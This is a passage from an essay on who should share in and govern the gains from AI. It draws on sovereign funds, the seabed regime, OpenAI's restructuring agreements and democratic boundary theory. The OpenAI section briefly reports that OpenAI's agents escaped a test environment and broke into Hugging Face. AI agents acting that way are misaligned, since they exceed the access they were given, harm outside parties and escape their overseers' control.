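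Norway protects future people with a spending rule instead. It puts its oil revenue into a fund that invests abroad, and since 2001 governments have aimed to spend only the fund's expected return after inflation. They first estimated that return at 4 percent a year, then lowered the estimate to 3 percent in 2017. The fund has grown from about 600 billion kroner in 2001 to more than 20 trillion, so a year's spending at 3 percent is now about as large as the whole fund was then. A fund that earns 3 percent after inflation but pays out 5 percent, the rate Sanders's office used for its AI fund, loses almost two-thirds of its real value in fifty years.

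Norway's rule is a guideline, which parliament could abandon by an ordinary vote. It has held up well so far, but Norway is a rich country with stable politics. The rule also preserves the fund's total value without giving any individual a claim to part of it, so a future parliament could keep to 3 percent and spend everything it withdrew on pensioners.

The signers could give future people a more definite stake by holding back part of the stock in an AI fund and issuing it to people as they are born. The reserve could be smaller if shares were reused, like the expiring shares in Bristol Bay, which the corporation takes back when the holder dies and gives to someone else. Worldwide, reused shares would not be enough by themselves, since births outnumber deaths by about two to one. But the United Nations expects the population to rise from about 8.3 billion to a peak of around 10.3 billion.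 If every share expired at death, holding back about a fifth of the total would provide an equal share for everyone up to that peak. If shares could be inherited, the reserve would have to be much larger.

Nobody has tried to reserve a share of income for future generations worldwide. The nearest large precedent is probably Kuwait, which from 1976 put at least a tenth of state revenue into a Future Generations Fund. The government drew heavily on the fund after Iraq invaded in 1990, which may well have been in future Kuwaitis' interest. In 2020, when money was short, parliament stopped the transfers for any year without a budget surplus, and future Kuwaitis had no right to them that a court could enforce.

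A weakness of all three methods is that the living appoint the guardian and can usually dismiss it. Welsh ministers choose the commissioner whose job is to criticize them. Israel's parliament appointed a commissioner for future generations in 2001 and never replaced him after his term ended in 2006. Courts also appoint guardians for small children, but a child can grow up and sue a guardian who stole the money. The people who fail the unborn might be dead by the time the unborn could complain.

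The living can bind themselves to some extent by putting the reserved shares in a trust outside the control of any one government, letting charities or young people sue on behalf of the unborn, and requiring periodic reviews. The drawback is that a trust nobody can raid is also hard to correct, and people in 2100 may want something its founders never thought of. Still, a reserved share seems the best of the three for dividing AI gains, because it requires only a guess about how many people will be born, whereas a commissioner has to guess what they will want.

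### AI systems as possible parties

Some philosophers and legal scholars think that future AI systems might also become parties, if they come to have interests of their own. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021), consider artificial minds that could get far more well-being than humans from the same resources. They suggest that humans and such minds could both do well, because even 0.01 percent of a vastly larger economy might give humans most of what they want. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein make a strategic argument that letting AIs own property and enforce contracts would allow them to gain by trading with people and give them something to lose by attacking. Such an AI could bargain, which the unborn cannot do. The main objection is that nobody can reliably tell whether an AI has interests, and its developer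 shapes what it appears to want. The developer also decides how many copies to run, so if each copy counted as a party, a company could outvote a country by running more of them.

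## The case for humanity as a whole

The broadest claim to the gains from AI is that they belong to everybody. AI companies rely on mathematics, science and writing that people all over the world have built up over centuries, and nobody can work out how much each person contributed. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh use this point, along with four others, to argue that the benefits of advanced technology belong to the world. Gabriel works at Google DeepMind, one of the companies that would have to share.

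The case begins with two inventions. In the early 1600s the Chamberlens, a family of barber-surgeons in London, developed forceps that could save mothers and babies in difficult births. They kept the instrument secret for more than three generations to protect their business, and most women went without it until a Flemish surgeon published his own version in 1723. When the Volvo engineer Nils Bohlin invented the modern seat belt in 1959, Volvo let other carmakers use the design for free. The belt has probably saved at least 250,000 lives in the United States alone. Volvo needed no treaty to do this, and people who drove other makes of car benefited from its decision without being parties to any agreement.

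### Five arguments for a universal claim

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh's thesis, which they call the Central Claim, is that everyone is entitled to benefit materially from technologies that transform many areas of life and create enormous value. "Materially" means that people must get something, such as better medicine or money, and not just an opportunity to benefit.

One argument is that people have a human right to technology they need for essentials such as food and health care. The claim ends once they have those essentials. When a government fails to provide them, the duty may pass to whoever is able to help, which could be an AI company.

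Another argument appeals to a duty to do good. Most people would agree that someone who can do something extraordinarily good with little sacrifice ought to do it, and sharing AI could require little sacrifice from its developers compared with the good it would do. A critic can answer that developers have spent vast sums and years of effort, so the sacrifice is not small in absolute terms. Some philosophers also think sharing would be generous but not morally required.

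A third reason is that people's life chances depend on luck, which is much like Pogge's objection to privilege inherited through nationality. A child born in sub-Saharan Africa is 15 times more likely to die before the age of five than one born in a rich country. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh think the fortunate have a responsibility to make life chances fairer, and that technology is an especially powerful way to do it. Many people would agree that the difference is unfair but deny that those who didn't cause it have a duty to correct it.

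The argument from shared knowledge is that developers profit from ideas earlier generations left for common use, so they should give something back. Developers also depend on people working today, including teachers, taxpayers and those who mine the minerals for chips. The philosopher Robert Nozick argued that people don't owe anything for benefits they passively receive, but Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that AI companies actively collect public knowledge on an industrial scale. It is harder to say what a small child or a fisherman on a remote island has contributed. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh answer that nobody can measure each person's contribution, so paying everyone is the best practical way to avoid leaving contributors out.

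The last argument builds on Beitz's view of the world economy as a common scheme of cooperation. If its rules are unjust, the people and companies that profit from them share a duty to remedy the injustice. This argument depends on a disputed view of what is wrong with the world economy, and even those who accept that view usually place the main duty on rich countries.

The five arguments support each other, but they imply different divisions of the money. Under the human rights argument, most of it would go to the world's poorest people, while under the argument from shared knowledge, everyone would get something. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh conclude that everyone is owed something "significant" but do not say how much.

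They also leave open how people should benefit. Free or cheap access to AI could count as a benefit, but the two billion people without an internet connection would get nothing from a free chatbot. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh doubt that markets alone can do enough.

Developers may still keep a larger share than other people. The article of the Universal Declaration that gives everyone a share in scientific progress also protects the interests of authors and inventors, and Gabriel and Kasirzadeh accept that larger contributions may deserve larger returns. But they deny that developers have a moral right to keep all the benefits. It is hard to explain how one company's invention could oblige everyone else to leave the technology alone, especially when so many of them helped make it possible. On this view, a company could keep most of the profit from an AI model as long as everyone else also gained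 something substantial.

This is a strong case for treating all of humanity as a beneficiary, but not yet as a party. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh separate the claim to benefit from any right to govern the technology, and a company could satisfy that claim without asking anyone's permission, as Volvo did. Each person holds the claim they describe, so it doesn't depend on humanity being a single owner. A settlement that treats humanity as a party does need something like a single owner, because someone must be able to accept or refuse the terms on humanity's behalf.

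### The seabed as common heritage

René Cassin, who helped write the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, regarded science as part of the "common heritage of mankind." In law, that phrase describes a resource that no state owns and that some institution must manage for everyone's benefit. Governments have applied it most fully to the deep seabed. Potato-sized lumps containing nickel, cobalt, copper and manganese cover large parts of the Pacific floor. In 1967 Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the United Nations, proposed that these minerals should belong to everyone.

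The 1982 United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea adopted the idea for the seabed beyond national limits, which it calls "the Area." Under its section *Principles Governing the Area*, no state, company or person may own any part of the Area, and all rights to its resources are "vested in mankind as a whole, on whose behalf the Authority shall act." The International Seabed Authority must share the financial benefits fairly, with particular attention to developing countries and to peoples who are not yet independent or self-governing.

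The convention gives mankind a representative, the Authority, with a legal duty to act for it. But the Authority's members are the states that have joined the convention, plus the European Union, so mankind is represented only by governments acting together. Peoples without independence are listed as beneficiaries but have no vote, and the governments that do vote may represent their own citizens badly, as critics of Rawls complained.

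The United States, West Germany and the United Kingdom refused to sign in 1982. Among other things, they objected to limits on how much metal companies could produce, to voting rules that gave them too little influence, and to a requirement that mining companies sell their technology to a mining enterprise run by the Authority. By late 1993 enough countries had ratified the convention to bring it into force a year later, but nearly all of them were developing countries. The Authority was about to start work without most of the states that had the money and technology to mine.

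Talks between 1990 and 1994 produced a second agreement, which resolved the dispute through what the International Seabed Authority (2002) calls "significant changes." The UN General Assembly adopted it as the best way to achieve universal participation. Its preamble, in the European Union's published text, mentions "market-oriented approaches." The agreement removed the production limits and the compulsory sale of technology, and changed how the Authority makes decisions. Wolfrum (1995), in *The Decision-Making Process According to Sec. 3 of the Annex*, considered the change to decision-making necessary to win wider acceptance for the seabed regime.

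The new voting rules favour mining. The Authority's council has 36 members, some of whom sit in groups called chambers. Three chambers have only four members each, for large consumers of the metals, large investors in seabed mining and large exporters. Under the agreement, as published by ChanRobles Virtual Law Library, the council must approve a mining plan that its expert commission recommends unless two-thirds of those voting reject it, including a majority in every chamber. If two members of the same four-member chamber voted for a recommended plan, it would go ahead even if the other 34 council members voted against it. It would also go ahead if the council missed the deadline for a decision, normally 60 days.

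Germany then joined in 1994 and the United Kingdom in 1997. The agreement reserved a council seat for whichever state had the largest economy when the convention came into force, which was the United States, but the US Senate has never approved the convention. By staying out, the industrial states obtained terms they had failed to get in 1982. The developing countries had a reason to give way, since a large share of the profits would be worth nothing if no mining happened. Still, mankind's claim became weaker because a few rich countries were able to wait.

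The Authority has no mining profits to share yet because no company has begun commercial-scale seabed mining, according to The Maritime Executive's *US Deep-Sea Mining Claim Areas Now Rival ISA Licenses in Size*. The Authority has issued 31 exploration contracts, and the companies that hold them must offer training to people from developing countries. But in July 2026 its council again put off finishing the rules for mining itself, according to Eco-Business' *UN regulator delays deep-sea mining rules, extends disputed exploration deal*.

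Environmental risk is a large part of the reason. More than 40 governments want a moratorium until scientists know more, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Nations Meeting in Jamaica Urged to Maintain Deep-Sea Mining Moratorium* (2026). To them, the best use of mankind's property may be to leave it on the seabed. Even if mining went ahead, individuals might hardly notice the proceeds. Ten mines each paying the Authority $100 million a year would raise about 12 cents a year for each person on earth.

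The United States now wants to license seabed mining without the Authority. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits for international waters under an American law from 1980. The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, applied through its American subsidiary within days. In the main area of interest, between Hawaii and Mexico, companies have since applied for or received American rights to about half as much seabed as the Authority has set aside for mining. The Maritime Executive reports that some of these claims overlap with areas the Authority has reserved to benefit developing countries.

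The United States can argue that a treaty it never joined does not bind it. Other countries reply that the common heritage principle has become part of customary law, which binds everyone. An international court could not easily settle this, because the United States would have to agree to appear. In September 2026 two conservation groups sued the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, the American agency in charge, after it certified The Metals Company's application to explore. They accuse the agency of withholding documents the public should have been able to review, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026). The suit concerns American procedure, so winning it would not establish that mankind owns the metals.

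On November 9 The Metals Company said it expected a decision on its exploration licence and commercial mining permit by mid-December, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026). If the company starts mining on an American permit, the International Seabed Authority, which acts on behalf of mankind, might receive none of the proceeds from the first commercial seabed mine.

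AI would be a harder case than the seabed in one respect. Governments declared the seabed common heritage before anyone was mining it, so they had no owners to compensate. Companies already own AI models, so declaring them common heritage now would take property from investors who paid for it. A narrower version might cover only a share of future profits, or only models that governments paid for. Either way, the seabed's history suggests that the countries with the leading companies would have to join, and that they would demand major concessions in return.

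### OpenAI's agreement with California

OpenAI is a very different example, because its own founding documents name humanity as the beneficiary. Its founders set it up in Delaware in 2015 as a nonprofit whose mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, or AI about as capable as people across most kinds of work, benefits all of humanity. The nonprofit later created a commercial arm to raise money. In 2024 OpenAI planned to make that arm an independent company, but the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in their states, objected to removing the nonprofit's control. In October 2025 they accepted a plan that turned the commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, which may pursue a stated public purpose as well as profit. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the power to appoint and remove the corporation's directors.

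The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) names two parties, OpenAI's nonprofit and Attorney General Rob Bonta, acting "on behalf of the People of the State of California." A senior official in his department signed for him, and a lawyer from OpenAI's operating company signed for the nonprofit. The word "humanity" appears in it once, in a passage crediting California with the talent and ideas that will help AI to benefit everyone.

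Some of the terms could protect people anywhere. On questions of safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits. A safety committee of the nonprofit's board can stop the release of an AI model. Other terms are mainly for California.

| Subject | What California obtained | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Headquarters | The nonprofit and the company will both have theirs in the state | Directors' legal duties and the mission come first |
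| Charitable assets | OpenAI agrees that the nonprofit's assets in the state "benefit the People of California" | The memorandum guarantees Californians no particular sum |
| Meetings | A committee of the nonprofit's board will be available twice a year, and senior company staff every quarter | These are meetings, with no power to give orders |
| Advance notice | 21 days' warning before the nonprofit agrees to a change of control, a change of mission, weaker voting rights for itself or a move out of the state | The memorandum gives the attorney general no veto |
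| Outside experts | The nonprofit pays for experts the attorney general hires to review those changes | Only reasonable costs |

The memorandum also praises OpenAI for bringing California thousands of jobs and more than $1 billion a year in economic benefits. In return, Bonta agreed not to object to the restructuring.

The parties agreed to take any dispute to the state court in San Francisco. They can end the memorandum only if both consent in writing, so OpenAI cannot withdraw alone, but Bonta or a successor could agree with OpenAI to end it without anyone else's consent. A schoolteacher in Indonesia belongs to the group that OpenAI exists to benefit, but nothing in the memorandum allows her to enforce it or object to its cancellation. The attorney general did reserve his other legal powers, so he could still sue under charity law if he thought the nonprofit had betrayed its purpose.

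Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, claimed a wider role. Under state law, she represents the beneficiaries of a nonprofit, "i.e., 'all of humanity' in the case of OpenAI," according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Her office spent more than a year on its review, hired an investment bank to examine the finances, and obtained most of the same promises about safety and control. But she is elected by the voters of a state with about a million people, or about one in 8,000 of the world's population. Delaware also earns a large part of its revenue from companies that incorporate there, which gives its officials a reason not to drive them away.

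The foundation's shares in the company are worth close to $200 billion, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by lawyers and advocates who criticized the restructuring. That is about $24 for each person on earth. In March the foundation said it would spend at least $1 billion over the next year, or roughly 12 cents per person. The law requires an ordinary private foundation to pay out about 5 percent of its assets a year, which here would be about $10 billion.

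Humanity also gave something up in the restructuring. Previously, anything above the cap on investors' returns would have gone to the nonprofit. If the caps had added up to $1 trillion and OpenAI became worth $10 trillion, the nonprofit would have received $9 trillion. Its current stake of about a quarter of the company would be worth about $2.5 trillion. At OpenAI's recent value of roughly $850 billion, the nonprofit might have received nothing under those caps. The new arrangement is better for the nonprofit if OpenAI does moderately well, but much worse if AI produces the kind of windfall a settlement is supposed to share. Jennings and Bonta accepted this exchange on behalf of people who had no chance to discuss it.

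The foundation's money could also go to a smaller group instead of humanity. In June 2026 the foundation became a founding partner of RAISE US, which helps American workers adapt to AI, while several other technology companies appear to have paid for their part out of company funds. Not For Private Gain also notes that OpenAI has not said whose shares it would use if it gave the American government a 5 percent stake. If the shares came from the foundation, Americans would get shares meant for everyone, and the company's other investors would lose nothing.

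In September, Not For Private Gain assessed 20 of OpenAI's commitments to the attorneys general. It found that OpenAI was keeping five and was presumably keeping another eight, for which there was no public sign of a breach. It rated three as possibly broken, one as partly kept and one as uncertain. The remaining two were not yet due. One, due in late October, was a promise to have a second director, besides the chair of the safety committee, who serves only on the nonprofit's board.

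The three possible breaches concern whether the company puts safety ahead of profit, whether it gives the nonprofit enough staff and resources, and whether most of its directors are really independent. The campaign's main evidence on safety was OpenAI's disclosure in July that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI took about a week to realize that its own agents were responsible. The incident doesn't prove that directors put profit first, since a company can make mistakes while trying to be careful. The safety committee also appears to have some power. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in May that it had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed.

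Much of the relevant information is secret, including the contract that gives the committee its right to approve safety decisions. Not For Private Gain could only publish its concerns and urge the attorneys general, Bonta and Jennings, to pay attention. If they disagree with the campaign or are busy with other cases, it has no obvious way to make them act.

Elon Musk did get to trial. He had co-founded OpenAI and given it $38 million, and he accused its leaders of turning a charity into a business for their own gain. The public usually can't sue to enforce a charity's purpose, but Musk could argue that OpenAI had broken promises it made to him as a donor. He also owned a competing AI company, so his interests differed from humanity's. On May 18, 2026, a nine-person jury found that he had sued too late, and the judge accepted its verdict, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court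 battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Tabios (2026) writes in *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* that the jury took less than two hours.

The jurors answered only the questions about timing and did not rule on the accusations themselves. Musk complained about this when he announced that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026). There was no sign of a ruling on the appeal by early December. No court has therefore decided whether OpenAI's leaders betrayed its mission, and the verdict doesn't show that they kept to it.

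### Whether a trust can replace a signature

A sceptic can object that "humanity" is only a name in these arrangements. A party can refuse an offer, or sue if the other side breaks its word, but humanity has no official who can do either. Others therefore act in its name for their own reasons. Governments at the seabed Authority want contracts for their companies, and Bonta answers to Californian voters who like having OpenAI's jobs. If Jennings had traded the nonprofit's control for new offices in Delaware, a voter in Kenya could not have voted her out.

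The law often protects people who never signed anything. When a grandmother leaves $50,000 in trust for a newborn child, the trustee has to use it for the child, and a court can replace a trustee who steals it. The child doesn't have to agree to the trust or even know about it. The law similarly protects people who have no contract with a charity, such as those who rely on a food bank, by letting an attorney general sue on their behalf.

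OpenAI's restructuring gives this reply some support. Its first plan would have ended the nonprofit's control, but two officials with a legal duty to protect the charity made it reconsider. Without the charity, humanity would probably have had no one representing it in the negotiations. A windfall clause that a trust could enforce and a guardian for people not yet born would both rely on the same kind of protection.

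A grandmother's trust that owes one child $50,000 is easier to enforce than OpenAI's duty to benefit "all of humanity," because a judge can see whether the money is missing. OpenAI's duty doesn't specify how much anyone should receive, and nearly every useful product benefits somebody. A judge would struggle to find that OpenAI's foundation had spent too little in Nigeria or too much in San Francisco. A trust for the gains from AI would be much stronger if its terms set a definite amount, such as a fixed share of profits, and required equal payments or a stated preference for the poor.

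The agreement would also need more than one or two enforcers. Suppose each enforcer has a 30 percent chance of acting when a company breaks its promise. With a single attorney general, no one would act 70 percent of the time. If ten enforcers on different continents could each sue, and each decided independently, that would fall to about 3 percent. In practice they would influence one another, so the improvement would be smaller. Companies would also be less willing to sign an agreement that let ten enforcers sue them.

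Even a well-designed trust can guard only the share humanity is given, and the company, its investors and a few officials may have bargained over the size of that share beforehand. That happened at OpenAI, where the foundation ended up with about a quarter of the company and lost its claim to everything above the cap. A representative chosen by people in many countries might have accepted the same terms or might have refused to give up the cap. Developing countries were in a somewhat better position at the seabed talks. They had to make concessions in 1994, but their governments took part in the negotiations and could have refused.

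## Which principle should decide who is included

If people in many countries are to choose a representative, somebody first has to decide who can vote. A vote can't settle that, because it would need its own list of voters, and so would a vote on that list. The political theorist Frederick Whelan named this the *boundary problem* in 1983. He concluded that people can't decide democratically who belongs to the group, because democracy can't begin until the group exists. Robert Dahl, another political theorist, had complained in 1970 that the great political philosophers had almost totally neglected the question, as Arrhenius recalls in *The Democratic Boundary Problem Reconsidered*.

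A lot can depend on who is included. In 1998 Northern Ireland and the Republic of Ireland each held a referendum on the Good Friday peace agreement, while the British government represented people in Great Britain. Arrhenius points out that a unionist might have wanted the whole United Kingdom to vote, or Northern Ireland alone, and that a nationalist would have called either boundary arbitrary. They could disagree about this and both be sincere democrats. An estimated 96 percent of Northern Ireland's Catholics supported the agreement but only 52 percent of its Protestants, so it would have passed only narrowly under a rule requiring a majority in each community.

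Arrhenius thinks people can escape the regress by arguing about the right principle of inclusion instead of voting on it, since majority belief doesn't make a theory of democracy correct. That is probably right, but someone still has to apply the principle, and whoever has that power may prefer one that includes few parties.

An invented case helps to compare the main principles. Two large states, with 500 million residents in total, sign an agreement with the three leading AI firms. The firms pay a tenth of their profits, or $50 billion a year, into a fund that gives each resident $100 a year. In return, the states freeze the firms' taxes for thirty years and drop their rules against automated phone services. As a result, two million call-centre workers in a third country each lose about $5,000 a year. The states also make it a crime for anyone, anywhere, to train a very large AI model without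 a licence from them. A fourth country makes the only machines that can produce the firms' chips.

### Everyone the agreement affects

Sweden built its Barsebäck nuclear plant just across the water from Copenhagen. Arrhenius argues that Danes would have suffered most of the harm from a serious accident but had hardly any democratic say in where the plant was built or when it would close. The *all-affected principle*, which gives a say to everyone whose interests a decision affects, would have included them. The political theorist Robert Goodin argues in *Proximity Principle, Adieu* that national electorates used to approximate the affected group fairly well, since people mostly affected those who lived near them. The approximation is poor in the AI case, where the call-centre workers live abroad and each lose 50 times what a resident gains.

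The principle would include the workers and probably everyone else on earth. The decision to pay only residents costs a farmer in Malawi $6.25 a year, which is what each person would have received if the fund had paid all eight billion. The principle would also include people not yet born, such as a child who will grow up under the tax freeze. Goodin defended it in *Enfranchising all affected interests, and its alternatives* (2007) and accepted that it leads to something close to a worldwide electorate. Dahl thought it was probably the best general principle anyone would find, but he was troubled when a Latin American friend suggested, half seriously, that his own people should take part in American elections.

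The political philosopher David Miller objects that the principle is circular. The call-centre workers lose only if the states drop their phone rules, so nobody can know whether to consult them until the states have decided. Arrhenius replies that a decision affects people if its possible outcomes differ for them. The workers have $5,000 a year at stake whichever way the decision goes, so they count from the start. Arrhenius would exclude people who would have a stake only in a different decision.

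This reply gives a lot of power to whoever writes the agenda. If the negotiators never consider a worldwide fund, the farmer in Malawi has nothing at stake in the options before them and is excluded. A fairer test would consider every option the parties could realistically have chosen, which would include most of the world's people again.

The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick had a different worry. If four men propose to a woman, her answer affects all of them, but nobody thinks the five should vote on whom she marries. Arrhenius answers that a say can take many forms, including a vote, a veto or a chance to argue. The woman has a veto, and the suitors may try to persuade her. The answer works, but it leaves open how much influence the call-centre workers should have. Deciding that requires a further theory of which interests matter and how much.

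In *The All Affected Principle*, Angell and Huseby compare several ways to weight votes. One makes each person's weight proportional to what they have at stake. If dollars measured the stakes, each worker would have 50 votes for every resident's one. The workers would still lose by 500 million votes to 100 million, because the residents gain five times as much in total. Another method gives everyone the same total voting power to spread over many decisions, so the workers could use most of theirs on this one.

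Proportional weights cause more trouble once future people have votes. Arrhenius has proposed "guardian angels" who would vote in their interests. According to Bowman's collection *Studies on the Democratic Boundary Problem* (2022), he finds that some versions of the all-affected principle then lead to total utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the greatest sum of well-being. A large enough future population could therefore outvote everyone now alive.

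### Everyone the agreement binds

The *all-subjected principle* gives a say only to people whom a decision binds or coerces. Abizadeh (2008) makes a well-known argument of this kind about immigration in *Democratic Theory and Border Coercion*. The argument starts from the idea that people should be able to direct their own lives. Coercion always interferes with that, because it subjects one person to another's will. Even a slave whose master allows an otherwise decent range of choices is subject to the master's will. Coercion therefore needs a justification, and democrats believe that the people coerced must be able to take part in justifying it as free equals. Border guards coerce foreigners as well as citizens, so a democratic state owes foreigners a part in deciding how it controls its borders, or at least in deciding that it may control them alone.

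Abizadeh requires actual participation. Laws that everyone has good reason to accept still lack democratic legitimacy if an enlightened autocrat issued them. Other philosophers rely on imagined choices. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), for example, applies Rawls's veil of ignorance to AI and suggests that people behind the veil might oppose large gaps between those who gain from the technology and those who lose. An AI fund could meet that standard, but in Abizadeh's view it would still wrong the people it coerced if they had no part in making it.

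In the invented case, the all-subjected principle would admit the residents of the two states, who live under the tax freeze. It would also admit AI developers abroad, who face prison if they break the licensing rule. But it would leave out the call-centre workers, because nobody threatens them and they only lose customers. A defender can say that businesses lose customers to cheaper rivals all the time, and that most economic change would stop if everyone who lost that way had a vote. That defence is weaker here, because two governments agreed to the change as part of a bargain.

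It is also hard to say who is subject to a law. Goodin and Arrhenius list the possible readings in Bowman's collection. On a narrow reading, the licensing rule applies only to people who train very large models, so only the three firms and a few rivals would vote on it. By the same logic, Swedes who never drive could not vote on a law requiring drivers to wear seat belts. On a wide reading, the rule applies to everybody, because anyone who trained such a model without a licence would commit a crime. The farmer in Malawi would then get a vote. Some real laws do apply to everybody, such as the part of the USA PATRIOT Act that forbids anyone anywhere to give material support to terrorists.

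Supporters can combine the two readings by counting everyone inside a country's territory, whatever they do there, and nobody outside it. Goodin and Arrhenius think this combination comes closest to matching existing electorates but assumes the boundary that the principle was supposed to justify. It also wouldn't help with a rule that openly claims to apply worldwide.

Another way to shorten the list is to count only some kinds of coercion. *Democratic Legitimacy and Coercively Enforced Borders* (2021) argues that states owe democratic justification only to people whom they coerce involuntarily and indefinitely. A foreign researcher who spent a summer in one of the two states might not qualify, but a country that could never train a large model without those states' permission probably would.

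Miller argued that border controls don't coerce foreigners, because they stop people from doing one thing but leave them free to do others (Abizadeh replied in *Democratic Legitimacy and State Coercion*, 2010). On Miller's view, a state that refused to sell chips to another country would not be coercing it. Punishing every other supplier that sold to that country would come much closer to coercion, and the draft superintelligence treaty would try to stop outsiders from getting chips from any source.

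### Anyone who could wreck it

Negotiators often begin by asking whose refusal would ruin the deal. A *power principle* would make those actors the parties, which here means the two states, the three firms and the country that makes the chip-making machines. The call-centre workers would be included only if their government had something the others needed, and the farmer and the unborn would be left out.

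Defenders of this principle usually argue that an agreement that collapses helps nobody, though whether inclusion makes agreements last is an empirical question. One objection is that the principle rewards threats. A group that learned to sabotage data centres would gain a place in the settlement, and a country that gave up its nuclear weapons might lose its place. Defenders could admit only those who can withhold something useful, such as the machines, and exclude those who can only do damage. But a nuclear-armed state may be too dangerous to leave out even if it contributes nothing.

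A more hopeful defence of an AI agreement among the powerful is that it might widen over time, as democracy within countries did. Goodin (2010), in *Global democracy*, notes that democracy within countries began with limits on arbitrary rule and with rulers who had to answer to a few other people. Votes for everyone came very late.

But Goodin also describes the middle-class Britons who won the vote in 1832 and were then in no hurry to share it. No British woman could vote for Parliament until 1918, 86 years later. Call-centre workers who had to wait that long for a say in the settlement would not live to get one, and by then the owners of AI might be too rich to challenge.

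### Consent from each person

The call-centre workers would be safest if the agreement needed the actual consent of everyone it affected. The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock explain why in *The Rule of Unanimity*, a chapter of their book *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). Any weaker rule lets the winning side make the losing side worse off without compensation, whereas under unanimity people who stand to lose can refuse to sign until the others compensate them. The workers in the example lose a total of $10 billion a year. If the fund paid them that much, it would still have $40 billion, or $80 for each resident, and both groups would have reason to sign.

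But a veto is worth far more than the loss it protects against. Buchanan and Tullock point out in *The Costs of Decision-Making* that when everyone must agree, each person's consent is worth the whole gain to the group. A worker who would be content with $5,000 might ask for $1 billion, knowing that the residents will lose $40 billion a year without his or her signature. If a thousand workers did the same, their demands would come to $1 trillion. When only two people must agree, a holdout can see that refusing also destroys his or her own gain, but in a larger group each person feels less responsible for failure and so concedes less.

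One remedy is a shared veto. Some towns let the owners of 20 percent of the nearby property block an exception to the zoning rules. A stubborn owner will hesitate to refuse a reasonable offer, because the neighbours may accept and leave the protest short of 20 percent. Under the same rule, 400,000 of the call-centre workers would have to object together. No single worker could extract a fortune, but as a group they could still reject an offer of $500 each. The rule would leave smaller minorities unprotected, such as older workers who lose more than average because they are unlikely to find another job.

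Buchanan and Tullock think sensible people might unanimously accept a rule that lets them be outvoted sometimes. Over a long series of decisions, each person expects to win some and lose some, and everyone avoids endless bargaining. This argument is much weaker for a single large AI settlement, because the call-centre workers already know whether they would win or lose, and they may not get a later decision in which to recover their losses.

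The two economists also expect the most trouble in very diverse groups, where agreement is hard to reach but people have the most to fear from being outvoted. They therefore think such groups should decide fewer things together. Humanity is the most diverse group of all, so on this reasoning a worldwide settlement should probably stick to a few simple terms, such as a fixed share of profits and compensation for large losses.

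A rule that requires consent still has to specify whose consent is necessary. Buchanan and Tullock would keep enlarging the group as long as the costs imposed on outsiders exceed the extra cost of reaching agreement with them. By that test the call-centre country should be included, since the agreement costs its workers $10 billion a year and adding one more government to the talks would cost far less. Bargaining with two million workers individually might not be worth the cost.

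### A share, a voice and a veto

The dispute is easier to manage if people can be included in different ways. The political theorist Rainer Bauböck (2017) proposes that decisions should take account of everyone whose interests they harm, that everyone subject to the law should have equal rights and ways to contest it, and that people with genuine ties to a particular democracy should have citizenship there. Pellegrino explains that Bauböck distinguishes the three groups because each boundary serves a different purpose. For example, protecting someone from coercion doesn't require making them a citizen.

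An AI settlement could similarly separate a share of the gains, a voice in the terms and a veto over them. People might qualify for a share because the agreement harms them, or because humanity has a claim to benefit from shared knowledge. A voice could include a right to make proposals, a hearing before the parties sign, and a way to challenge the terms afterwards. Only a few groups would need a veto, and some of those could hold it jointly.

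| Group | Share | Voice | Veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residents of the two states | About $80 a year each | Public debate and a vote | Shared, through a referendum in each state |
| The three firms | The profits they keep | A seat in the talks | Over the contract, but not over ordinary taxes |
| Call-centre workers | Compensation for lost pay | Hearings, and a right to sue if payments stop | Shared, over cuts to their compensation |
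| AI developers abroad | None | A right to appeal if refused a licence | None |
| The country that makes the machines | The price of its machines | A seat in the talks | Over the supply of its machines |
| The farmer in Malawi | A small payment, if the fund goes worldwide | Through a government or an elected delegate | None |
| People not yet born | Reserved shares | A guardian | None |

The division reduces the holdout problem, because billions of people could receive money and object to the terms without each having the power to stop the agreement. But those with a veto could later cut everyone else's share. *Democratising AI* makes the related point that decisions about sharing profits are acceptable only because the people affected want them. On that view, a say in governance comes before a share of the profits. In the table, the call-centre workers can block cuts to their own compensation,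 which partly meets this objection, but the farmer has no such protection.

A voice can also be worth little if officials are free to ignore it. *The Right to AI* (2025) goes well beyond such a hearing by calling for citizens to deliberate on how AI systems use data, what the systems aim for and how people can obtain redress. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026) suggests recording whether each rule on AI gives an affected person a right or only gives an agency a duty. Its example is a city's decision to approve an AI data centre. Officials, companies, scientists and environmental advocates decide or advise, while residents and nearby communities are affected whether or not anyone represents them. A resident who has a right to sue is in a much stronger position than one who has to rely on an agency to carry out its duty.

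A different compromise would limit what the parties may do. Goodin (2011), in *Democratically Binding*, argues that democracy should limit what voters can decide, even in an ideal world where anyone might vote. A settlement could keep a short list of parties and forbid them to harm outsiders without compensation. That would help the call-centre workers, provided an independent court decided what counted as harm. It would not help the farmer, because failing to give someone $6.25 isn't usually considered harm.

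### What would narrow the dispute

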